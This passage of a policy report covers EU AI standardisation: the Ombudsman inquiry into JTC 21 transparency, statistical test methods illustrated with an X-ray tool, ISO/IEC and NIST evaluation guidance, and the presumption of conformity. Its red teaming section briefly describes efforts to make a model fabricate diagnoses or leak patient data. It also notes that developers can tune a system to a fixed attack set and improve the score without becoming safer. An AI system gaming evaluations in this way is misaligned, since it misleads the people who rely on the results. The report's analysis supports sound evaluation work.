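Free access also threatens the finances of standards bodies, most of which sell their documents. Commission official Guillaume Roty nevertheless told a March 2026 hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the rulings mean standards should be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would create repositories where people could read these standards for free, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen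 standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), a comment from OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomes the proposal and lists access and uncertain legal status among the current system's problems.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory used both judgments in a complaint to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people should be able to see who writes them and how. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

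- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- make the minutes and working documents public;
- improve the balance between the interests that take part.

As a model, it proposed the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, addressed the Commission's earlier statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produce or for how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

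In its reply, the Commission changed its position and accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, though it still denied having any power over technical content so long as a standard meets the law. As evidence of its monitoring, it described a review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials read every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission also said it would use its own staff instead of outside consultants to assess the finished standards.

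The Commission said it held no data on the experts' professional affiliations. The committee's platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

The Commission refused to treat minutes and agendas like finished standards. It argued that these records have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, this requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

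That last argument supports letting people with an interest take part, but it is a poor reason to keep their interests secret, since a register of employers and clients would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. These bodies sell standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales. Privacy is a more serious concern, but the committee could address much of it by publishing only the number of people from each type of employer.

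Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was also dissatisfied with the level of transparency. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

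On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration. According to her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more in the process. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

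The finding clears only the Commission, since CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's authority. It does not establish whether industry has a majority in JTC 21. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, so any change will depend on the Commission or on new legislation.

The proposed Standardisation Regulation could bring some of that change. According to EUbusiness, it would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to effectively involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities in their work, and would add requirements on transparency and accountability. In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* of 3 December 2026, Small Business Standards and two other business groups supported the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small companies. The European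 Parliament and the Council of the EU have yet to agree on the law.

### Expertise and value judgments

The Commission defends industry's central role because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and because companies are the main users of the resulting specification. Without developers, a committee might demand a test that no laboratory could run, or miss a cheap one that would catch a serious fault.

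Companies that help write a standard also have to obey it, so the people who know best how strict a test could be may work for an employer that would benefit from a weaker one. This is a reason to hear from developers but also to include enough independent experts to challenge them. Without the money to hire its own engineers, a consumer group cannot easily tell whether a developer is right that a test is impractical.

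The dispute is sharper when a standard affects rights. Harmonised standards have traditionally covered health and safety, such as the chemicals in toys. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well. For example, it requires any remaining risks in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Suppose the X-ray tool misses twice as many cases in women as in men. Engineers can measure the difference and estimate the cost of reducing it, but their training does not qualify them to decide how large a difference women should have to accept.

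Standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make such decisions, according to *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The EESC, an advisory committee, has similar worries. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insists that standards must remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining.

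The Commission replies that it asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and that more civil society experts take part than in work on other safety standards. It adds that it reviews the standards itself, and that member states and the European Parliament can object if a standard does not meet the law's requirements. These controls outside the committee can stop a bad standard, but they come late, and after years of delay there would be strong pressure to accept an imperfect text.

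If the committee avoids value judgments, companies may end up making them instead of elected politicians. The draft on risk management does not set a level of acceptable risk, so the X-ray company would decide, at least at first, how many missed cases are acceptable. Hallensleben acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to regulate processes instead of outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak went further and said that a company could complete every step the standard requires and still cause harm.

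To make these choices, public bodies have to write the limits themselves. A medical regulator could set a maximum miss rate for each group of patients and leave the committee to specify how to measure it. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Officials would still need technical advice, much of it from companies, but the public would know who had made the decision.

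### The code of practice

The AI Act provides for a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show how they meet their obligations. The European Commission organised the drafting itself and invited developers, other companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders to apply directly to take part, so participants did not need a place in a national delegation.

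Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the work on the EU AI Code, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, according to *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, a report from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy. The 13 were publicly named, and many were academics. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, chaired the group on technical measures against risk.

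Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German organisation that monitors lobbying, complained that the Commission had given Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access to the drafting of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* sets out their case. The US government, by contrast, opposed the code as hostile to innovation.

Some special access was probably unavoidable, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and the drafters needed to know how those companies test them. Responsibility for the text was also clearer than in JTC 21, because named experts wrote it at the Commission's request. The experts did not need a consensus among the participants or a vote by national bodies, so filling a meeting with allies would have achieved less.

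Developers had another kind of influence. The code is voluntary, so the drafters had to consider whether the companies it was meant for would sign it. When the Commission published the final text in July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign.

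## How do test methods turn a claim such as accuracy into a measurement?

A test method is a procedure for deciding whether a claim holds. The tester defines the intended use, chooses a property and a metric for it, draws a sample of cases, fixes the test conditions, takes the measurement, states how uncertain it is and compares it with an acceptance threshold. Every step involves choices, so two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

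### From a claim to a metric

The X-ray company's slogan, "95% accurate", is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, in adults referred by a doctor for a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough, version 3 of the tool flags at least 95% of those who have the disease according to a CT scan. This claim specifies the patients, product version, metric and reference diagnosis, and it doesn't cover children.

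Evaluators of language models often start with something vaguer, such as the ability to answer science questions. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It advises them to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, state what they leave out and measure separate skills separately. They should then consider "construct validity", or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test made of textbook X-rays would have poor construct validity, because textbooks tend to show clear cases and hospitals see many unclear ones.

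For a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, each X-ray ends up in one of four groups:

- true positives (TP): sick patients whom the tool flags;
- false negatives (FN): sick patients whom it misses;
- true negatives (TN): healthy patients whom it clears;
- false positives (FP): healthy patients whom it flags.

Sensitivity and specificity follow from these counts:

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

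Suppose a tester runs the tool on 4,000 X-rays, 200 of them from patients with the disease. The tool flags 180 of the 200, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 3,496 of the 3,800 healthy patients, so its specificity is 92%. Most tools of this kind score each image and flag those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. A company could truthfully report 100% sensitivity for a tool that flags everyone, so both figures are needed, and they have to come from the same cut-off.

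Fairness needs a comparison between groups. One common measure compares how well the tool finds the disease in each:

Equal opportunity difference = sensitivity for men − sensitivity for women

If the 200 sick patients are half men and half women, and the tool finds 94 of the men and 86 of the women, its detection rates differ by 8 percentage points. The tool misses more than twice as many women as men. Other fairness measures compare false alarms or the share of people flagged, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. The tester should therefore name the measure before seeing the results.

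Standards can at least ensure that everyone uses the same formulas. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 slide set, lists ISO/IEC projects on metrics for classification, predicting numbers, recommendations and language tasks. With shared definitions, two laboratories that report "sensitivity" mean the same thing, but someone still has to decide whether sensitivity is the right metric for a hospital.

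### Drawing the sample and fixing the conditions

The sample should resemble the patients in the claim. The safest method is to include every eligible patient over some period, but this is expensive. If 5 in every 100 X-rays show the disease, the tester needs about 4,000 X-rays to get 200 sick patients. Picking 200 known cases from an archive is much cheaper, but these include only disease that doctors recognised. The hardest images, which everybody missed, are probably absent, which would make the tool look better than it is.

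The test images must also be new to the tool, since a model can do well on its training material without having learned anything general. NIST's new evaluation programme withholds its test data from models for this reason, and will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Evaluators of language models often use a public benchmark instead of drawing their own sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to read the questions themselves where possible, and to check how many there are, how varied they are and how the benchmark's makers graded the answers. If all the strong models score close to 100%, the benchmark is too easy to distinguish them. A human baseline helps in interpreting a score, because 10% could be a poor result on one test and an impressive one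 on another.

The tester then fixes the conditions. For the X-ray tool, these include the software version, the image resolution, the cut-off and whether a radiologist can overrule it. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and any tools the model can use. Internet access matters especially because a model may find the answers online, as Kristen Smith reports from NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks (*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026).

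Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another, which would then score below its real ability. The International Network's approach is to score all outputs the same way but let prompts vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should record every change and its effect on the result. Without that record, nobody can tell whether one model did better because it was more capable or because the evaluator worked harder on its prompt.

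### How uncertain is the result?

The company declares a sensitivity of 95%, and an independent tester finds 90%. Whether this contradicts the company depends on how many sick patients the test included, because any sample can be lucky or unlucky. Testers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, produces a range containing the true value about 95% of the time. (That 95% has nothing to do with the company's 95%.)

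The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions, including those from small samples. Call the observed sensitivity p̂ and the number of sick patients n. The interval contains every possible true sensitivity p that is close enough to p̂ for chance to explain the gap:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

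If the tool detects 18 of 20 sick patients, p̂ is 0.9 and n is 20. The top of the formula is 0.996 ± 0.163 and the bottom is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The table compares this result with two larger tests.

| Sick patients detected | Observed sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Effect on a claim of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% | The claim survives |
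| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | The claim fails |
| 197 of 200 | 98.5% | 96% to 99% | The test supports the claim |

The smallest test is consistent with the company's claim of 95%, but also with a sensitivity of 75%, because both values lie inside the interval. A test this small would usually miss a modest exaggeration. If the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, a test with 20 sick patients has only about a 32% chance of producing an interval that excludes 95%. With 200 sick patients, the chance is about 79%.

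The hospital should therefore decide before the test who has the burden of proof. Under a lenient rule, the claim stands unless the whole interval lies below 95%, which gives the company a reason to prefer small tests. A strict rule accepts the claim only if the whole interval lies at or above 95%. Even a perfect score on 72 sick patients would then fall just short. To pass, a tool that detected 97% of cases would need a test with about 460 sick patients, or about 9,200 X-rays at this hospital's rate of disease. The strict rule seems better for a medical tool because it keeps patients from bearing the risk of thin evidence, though it favours companies that can pay for large trials.

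A sample that is big enough for the main claim can be too small for a fairness check. The example had only 100 sick patients of each sex, so the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from roughly zero to more than 15 points. The tester cannot rule out that the tool works equally well for men and women, or that it is much worse for women.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, not for mistakes in the reference diagnosis or for patients who differ from the hospital's own. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so ten images of one patient should not count as ten patients.

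People who report benchmark results often don't specify what the uncertainty refers to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the exact questions in a benchmark) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. NIST applied both measures to 22 language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer usually wants to know how a model will perform on future questions, so the wider interval is usually the relevant one.

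NIST also used a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is, an approach related to item response theory in educational testing. The model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

### What AI adds

The Wilson calculation uses one result per patient, but an AI system's answers can vary between runs, so a single run can make the system look better or worse than it is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in which researchers ran each task five times. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions.

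Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistent they are. Suppose both succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails on the same 30% of tasks, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Over five runs, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, and the second does so on only about 17%. A hospital could send the first agent's weak cases to a doctor, but it would not know which of the second agent's answers to check.

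NIST found a similar pattern in two sets of benchmark questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent from run to run on questions about simple tables than on questions about whether an argument was valid. Reporting the two kinds of variation separately is therefore more useful than reporting only an average. Repeated runs don't replace new cases, though, because testing 20 X-rays ten times produces 200 results but covers only 20 sick patients.

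In the Princeton tests, accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The overall measure of reliability combined consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures. Newer models may do better, but the finding shows why a tester cannot infer reliability from accuracy and has to measure it separately.

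AI systems also depend on data in ways that are hard to inspect. Providers often train models on incompletely documented data that other people collected. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a small change in the kind of data a model receives can cause a large drop in performance. For instance, if most of the training images came from one make of scanner, a good result on images from that make may not predict how well the model performs on images from another.

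Repeating the full test after every update would often cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what providers can monitor continuously, what they need to test regularly and which changes require a full reassessment. For the X-ray tool, the hospital could track the share of patients flagged each week. That share is about 12% in the 4,000-patient example, and a jump to 20% would be a reason to investigate, but the hospital couldn't tell from the jump alone whether the tool or the mix of patients had changed. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment lists trusted methods and tools among the challenges.

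Open-ended outputs cause a further problem because they have no single right answer. Suppose the company adds a language model that drafts a written report on each X-ray. Raza and colleagues describe four ways to score a language model:

- compare its output with a reference answer;
- use the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers;
- run the output and see whether it works, which suits computer code;
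- have another model judge the output.

A good radiology report can take many forms, so the tester will probably need a judge, either a radiologist or a model. Radiologists are expensive and disagree with one another. A model can read thousands of reports, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and the model flags 80% of these but also 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 32 reports correctly and 48 wrongly, so the measured error rate will be 8%, twice the true rate of 4%.

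For this reason, the International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a model judge may give a report a high score for mentioning every part of the lung, even if the one sentence that matters is unclear.

Errors in the answer key can cause similar problems. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in a benchmark of customer service tasks, which meant that an agent could be rightly confident, solve a task and still lose marks. When they used only tasks that had been checked for such errors, almost all of the same agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

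### Reproducibility when outputs vary

If a system's outputs vary, two laboratories cannot expect identical results for every patient. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, such as sensitivity or error rate, under controlled variation.

A laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with the model version, the software and the seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices) all fixed. It would then vary conditions such as the seed, the hardware or the image noise, and record how much the metric changes. Fixed conditions alone would be simpler to test, but they often fail to reproduce real use, where a service runs on many machines under changing loads.

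Two laboratories might test the X-ray tool on the same 200 sick patients. If one detects 182 cases and the other 178, their sensitivities are 91% and 89%. The result is reproducible if they agreed beforehand to tolerate a difference of 3 percentage points. They could still disagree about 12 patients, with 8 detected only by the first laboratory and 4 only by the second.

This definition makes it possible to test variable systems, but those 12 patients might reasonably object to it. For a medical tool, the laboratories should probably also report how often the answer changes for the same patient. A stable result can also be wrong, since two laboratories can agree closely because they use the same poor reference diagnosis.

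Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply ready-made test environments so other laboratories can easily rerun the providers' tests. They also want providers to list the functions they have not tested. Both would help verify a declared figure, though an independent measurement would still need the laboratory's own images and conditions.

### Robustness tests and red teaming

A robustness test repeats a measurement under deliberately harder conditions. The tester could add noise to the 200 diseased X-rays, lower their contrast or imitate an older scanner, and then measure sensitivity again. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the tool may miss more disease on images from the hospital's old equipment. If it stays at 90%, the tool copes with those particular changes, but the result doesn't show how it would handle others.

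Testers may not guess which changes will affect an agent's performance. The agents in the Princeton study often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that did not respond in time, but could fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

Statistics can help if the tester draws changes at random from a defined range. If the tool's answer stays the same through 300 such changes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of changes in that range would alter it. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n. Formal verification, where feasible, can go further and prove that no change within a range alters the answer.

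A red team searches for failures, for example by trying to make the report-writing model invent a diagnosis or reveal another patient's details. One success proves that the failure is possible and gives the company something to fix, so red teaming is valuable for finding rare but serious failures, which a random sample of ordinary cases would probably miss.

A red team's failure to find anything is much harder to interpret. The 3/n rule does not apply, because the team does not choose its attacks at random, and someone more skilled might succeed at the first attempt. Such a result therefore means little without details of who was on the team, how long they had and how much access they got. Bisconti and Galisai recommend using people from outside the development team and regularly updating any library of attacks.

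Testers can turn red teaming into a repeatable measurement by running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the share that succeed. They can then use the results to compare versions of a system. But a developer who knows the attacks can block each one and improve the score without making the system much safer against new attacks.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The proof adds a theoretical reason to doubt one-off security tests, and NIST presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure.

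Methods for measuring robustness are still developing. In a November 2025 report on a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) said it was working on ways to assess robustness in more varied contexts and to carry measurement uncertainty through to its final scores.

### What the ISO/IEC documents require

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is the main international work on testing AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a technical specification published in November 2025, explains how to apply the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. The tester identifies the risks first, then chooses tests to address them. For example, if the X-ray company identified missed disease in women as a risk, it would plan a separate test for women. The document describes tests of data and models, and ways to measure how much of a system the tests have covered.

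Three other parts deal with more specific methods:

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* gives guidance on verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. In October 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) sent the first final draft back to the committee. A second reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming. The project began in April 2025 and is still in development.
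- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover systems that answer written prompts with text, including how to interpret the test results. It is also in development.

The general overview is the only one of these four parts known to be finished. Work on red teaming and text generators, where testers probably need the most help, is at an earlier stage.

ISO/IEC 25059 instead provides a "quality model", a structured list of properties that a good AI system might need. ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2023) describes it as a set of characteristics that people can use to check whether their requirements are complete. The list includes robustness and "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in. A hospital could use the list to notice that its contract covers sensitivity but gives radiologists no way to stop the tool.

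The 2023 edition is still in force, but a second is in development. ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* lists the new text as a draft for national bodies to vote on, although arc42, a software architecture website, already calls it a final draft. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) reports that the European enquiry on the same text closed in March 2026 and gives a publication date of July 2027. The formulas for measuring these properties are in a companion document, which the subcommittee is revising as ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*.

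The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview, and Part 2 (2023) gives a method for using mathematical proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2026) explains how to choose and apply statistical methods. The draft was open for comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026.

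### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and evaluation

NIST's guidance is voluntary and comes closer to the practical work of testing language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guidance still cited the first draft in July.

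Under AI 800-2, evaluators should record what each benchmark measures and whether that is the property of interest or only a stand-in for it. Reports should include a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty. According to Kristen Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to check, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people. For example, an automated benchmark could test whether a model answers questions about the signs of a lung disease correctly, but not whether radiologists make better decisions with its help.

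The Princeton researchers supported the draft but wanted it to treat reliability as a separate goal. NIST presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also asked that reports include the worst outcomes and the variation between runs. Their case is strongest for agents that act without supervision, because one wrong payment or deleted database can matter more than a small change in the average score.

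The draft known as AI 200-2 covers a wider range of systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced it on 7 August 2026, and comments closed on 6 October. The name plays on sports such as the decathlon, since an organisation assembles several tests into one assessment. "Events" and "Tools" produce the data, and "Blocks" are the things the data are about. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives its four stages, which the X-ray example can illustrate:

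| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it wants to miss fewer cases without overloading its radiologists |
| Define and construct | Choose sensitivity and reading time as measures, and plan an image test and a ward trial |
| Apply and measure | Run both tests and collect the data |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Work out what the results support, and what the tests left out |

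The ward trial matters because NIST wants organisations to assess a system's real-world effects as well as its benchmark scores. A sensitive tool could still slow the hospital down if radiologists had to check many false alarms. Like the NIST zero draft on TEVV, the framework leaves each organisation to set its own requirements.

### Methods without a pass mark

The general standards and NIST guidance set no minimum sensitivity for the X-ray tool. Bisconti and Galisai would leave such limits to sector profiles because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A hospital profile and a railway profile could then use the same robustness test with different limits, and laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise. One danger is that the medical device and digital technology authorities might each assume that the other is checking something.

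A critic could reply that no product can fail a test method that sets no threshold. The X-ray company could follow every step, report a sensitivity of 60% and truthfully say that it had used the standard method. The tool would still be bad, even though the hospital could rely on the measurement.

Marks, a compliance adviser, thinks the TEVV-Athlon draft is better for not having a fixed list of tests. Marks argues that organisations can become good at completing assessments without learning whether they assessed the right risk, and that a passing score can give managers false confidence. Marks cites the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Marks would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they did not test, rather than whether the system passed.

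Those are good questions for a hospital that can refuse to buy the tool. A patient has no such choice, and a regulator needs a consistent limit to treat competing companies equally. Goodhart's law is a reason to use several limits and fresh test data, but not to abandon limits.

A declared figure can itself serve as the threshold, so the critic's argument also goes too far. The company claimed 95%, and the tool found 180 of 200 cases, or 90%, which was enough to refute the claim. A shared method can therefore expose a false claim even if the standard contains no pass mark. It cannot reject a poor tool whose seller describes it honestly, or test a seller who declares nothing. Once its postponed rules apply, the AI Act will address the second problem for high-risk systems by requiring providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

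Raza and colleagues show that a general framework can include cut-offs. In their scheme, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets the lowest safety rating, whatever its other results. But it is difficult to set one cut-off that suits every sector. An agent with a rate of 19% would avoid the automatic penalty, although its ordinary score might still be low. For an agent that orders medicines, even 1% would probably be far too high, so a limit loose enough for every sector would protect very few patients.

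When nobody yet knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The X-ray tool could start in two hospitals where radiologists still read every image, and expand to others only if the results were good. A medical regulator could then use evidence from those hospitals to set a minimum sensitivity. Until then, someone would still have to decide how many missed cases should stop the rollout, preferably before it begins and with people outside the company involved.

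## What does meeting a standard prove, and who checks it?

If the X-ray company follows a harmonised standard, EU law gives it a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it does not. This helps the company in a dispute with a regulator, but the hospital learns very little from it about how many sick patients the tool finds. For many other high-risk AI systems, only the company that made the system has to check it before it goes on sale.

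### How the presumption works

Article 40 of the AI Act sets two conditions for the presumption of conformity. The European Commission must have cited the standard in the Official Journal, and the provider must conform to the standard or to the parts it relies on. When both conditions hold, the presumption applies automatically, without anyone issuing a document. The provider's own technical documentation lists the standards it has applied.

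The presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains. An authority can still show that the company does not follow the standard it lists, or that the system breaks the law anyway. The Commission therefore overstated the presumption when, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it called manufacturers that rely on cited standards "automatically deemed compliant". Article 82 also lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

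A presumption therefore differs from a certificate, which a third party issues after an assessment. The X-ray company could have the presumption before any outsider had seen its tool or files. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company could also use its own methods instead, but it would then have to explain and defend them.

An inspector can see how far the presumption reaches from Annex ZA, a table that matches provisions of the law with the clauses meant to cover them. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, CMS expects auditors and authorities to use this table to test whether a company's quality system and technical files cover its obligations. For example, to check whether the X-ray company can report serious incidents properly, an inspector can find the relevant clauses in Annex ZA and compare the company's procedures with them.

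If the table omits a provision or marks it as not covered, the company must prove compliance with that provision another way. According to ETSI's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is so far the only standard that gives this presumption under the AI Act. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

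EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system with at least 13 elements. These include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing before, during and after development, data management, incident reporting and a clear division of responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything", but also calls it one of the first building blocks.

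The second description is more accurate. Most of what a patient would care about is in Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself:

- risk management (Article 9);
- the quality of the data (Article 10);
- technical documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- information for users and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14);
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

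Meeting EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the X-ray tool is accurate. If the company declares a sensitivity of 95% and an inspector finds 90%, the inspector can pursue the matter under Article 15 without having to find fault with the quality management system.

Read literally, Article 40 does not attach a presumption to Article 17. For high-risk systems, it grants the presumption for the requirements in "Section 2" of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in Section 3. However, the EU's 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the Commission to request standards that will give a presumption for both sections. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 also suggests that it sees no problem. The amendments left the original sentence unchanged, though, so a court may eventually have to settle the question.

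The same amendments made Article 17 easier for smaller firms to meet. A firm's quality management system must be proportionate to its size, and small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may now comply with some elements in a simplified way, which previously only the very smallest could do. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which elements qualify. A small X-ray company might therefore meet the law with less paperwork than a large one, but it must still protect patients to the same level.

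### What the Commission checks before it cites a standard

The Commission reviews AI standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who assess standards in other fields. ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs EC HASTAC* shows the format: for each criterion, the reviewer ticks "fulfilled" or "not fulfilled" and can add comments. The criteria that the European Commission described to the Ombudsman include these:

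- The standard is consistent with EU law and does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
- It is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources.

The last criterion suits a product such as a toy better than a quality management system. Article 17 regulates the company, and one of its 13 elements is resource management, so a standard that supports Article 17 can hardly avoid covering resource management. The Commission presumably applied this criterion loosely to EN 18286.

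The criterion on tests will matter more for the unfinished standard on accuracy. The committee will have to define how closely two laboratories' results must agree to count as reproduced. It must also specify the sample and the reference diagnosis precisely enough that a company cannot pass by picking easy images.

The Commission used the same checklist for its February 2025 review and found problems with the drafts, including their level of detail. A vague requirement, such as a duty to test "adequately", would let the provider decide what counts as adequate. These were basic problems to find two months before the original deadline for the finished standards. Still, early reviews can catch faults before a standard is complete. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, it often discovered them only afterward and then had to reject the standard or send it back. Outsiders cannot easily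 judge how strictly the Commission applies its checklist, because they cannot see the working drafts.

Under EU law, the Commission must cite a standard without delay if the standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. If a member state or the European Parliament later objects, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### When a company can assess itself

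Every provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, even if the presumption applies. Under Article 43, who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system and, in some cases, on the standards the provider has applied.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider |
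| Biometric system, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, where these do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
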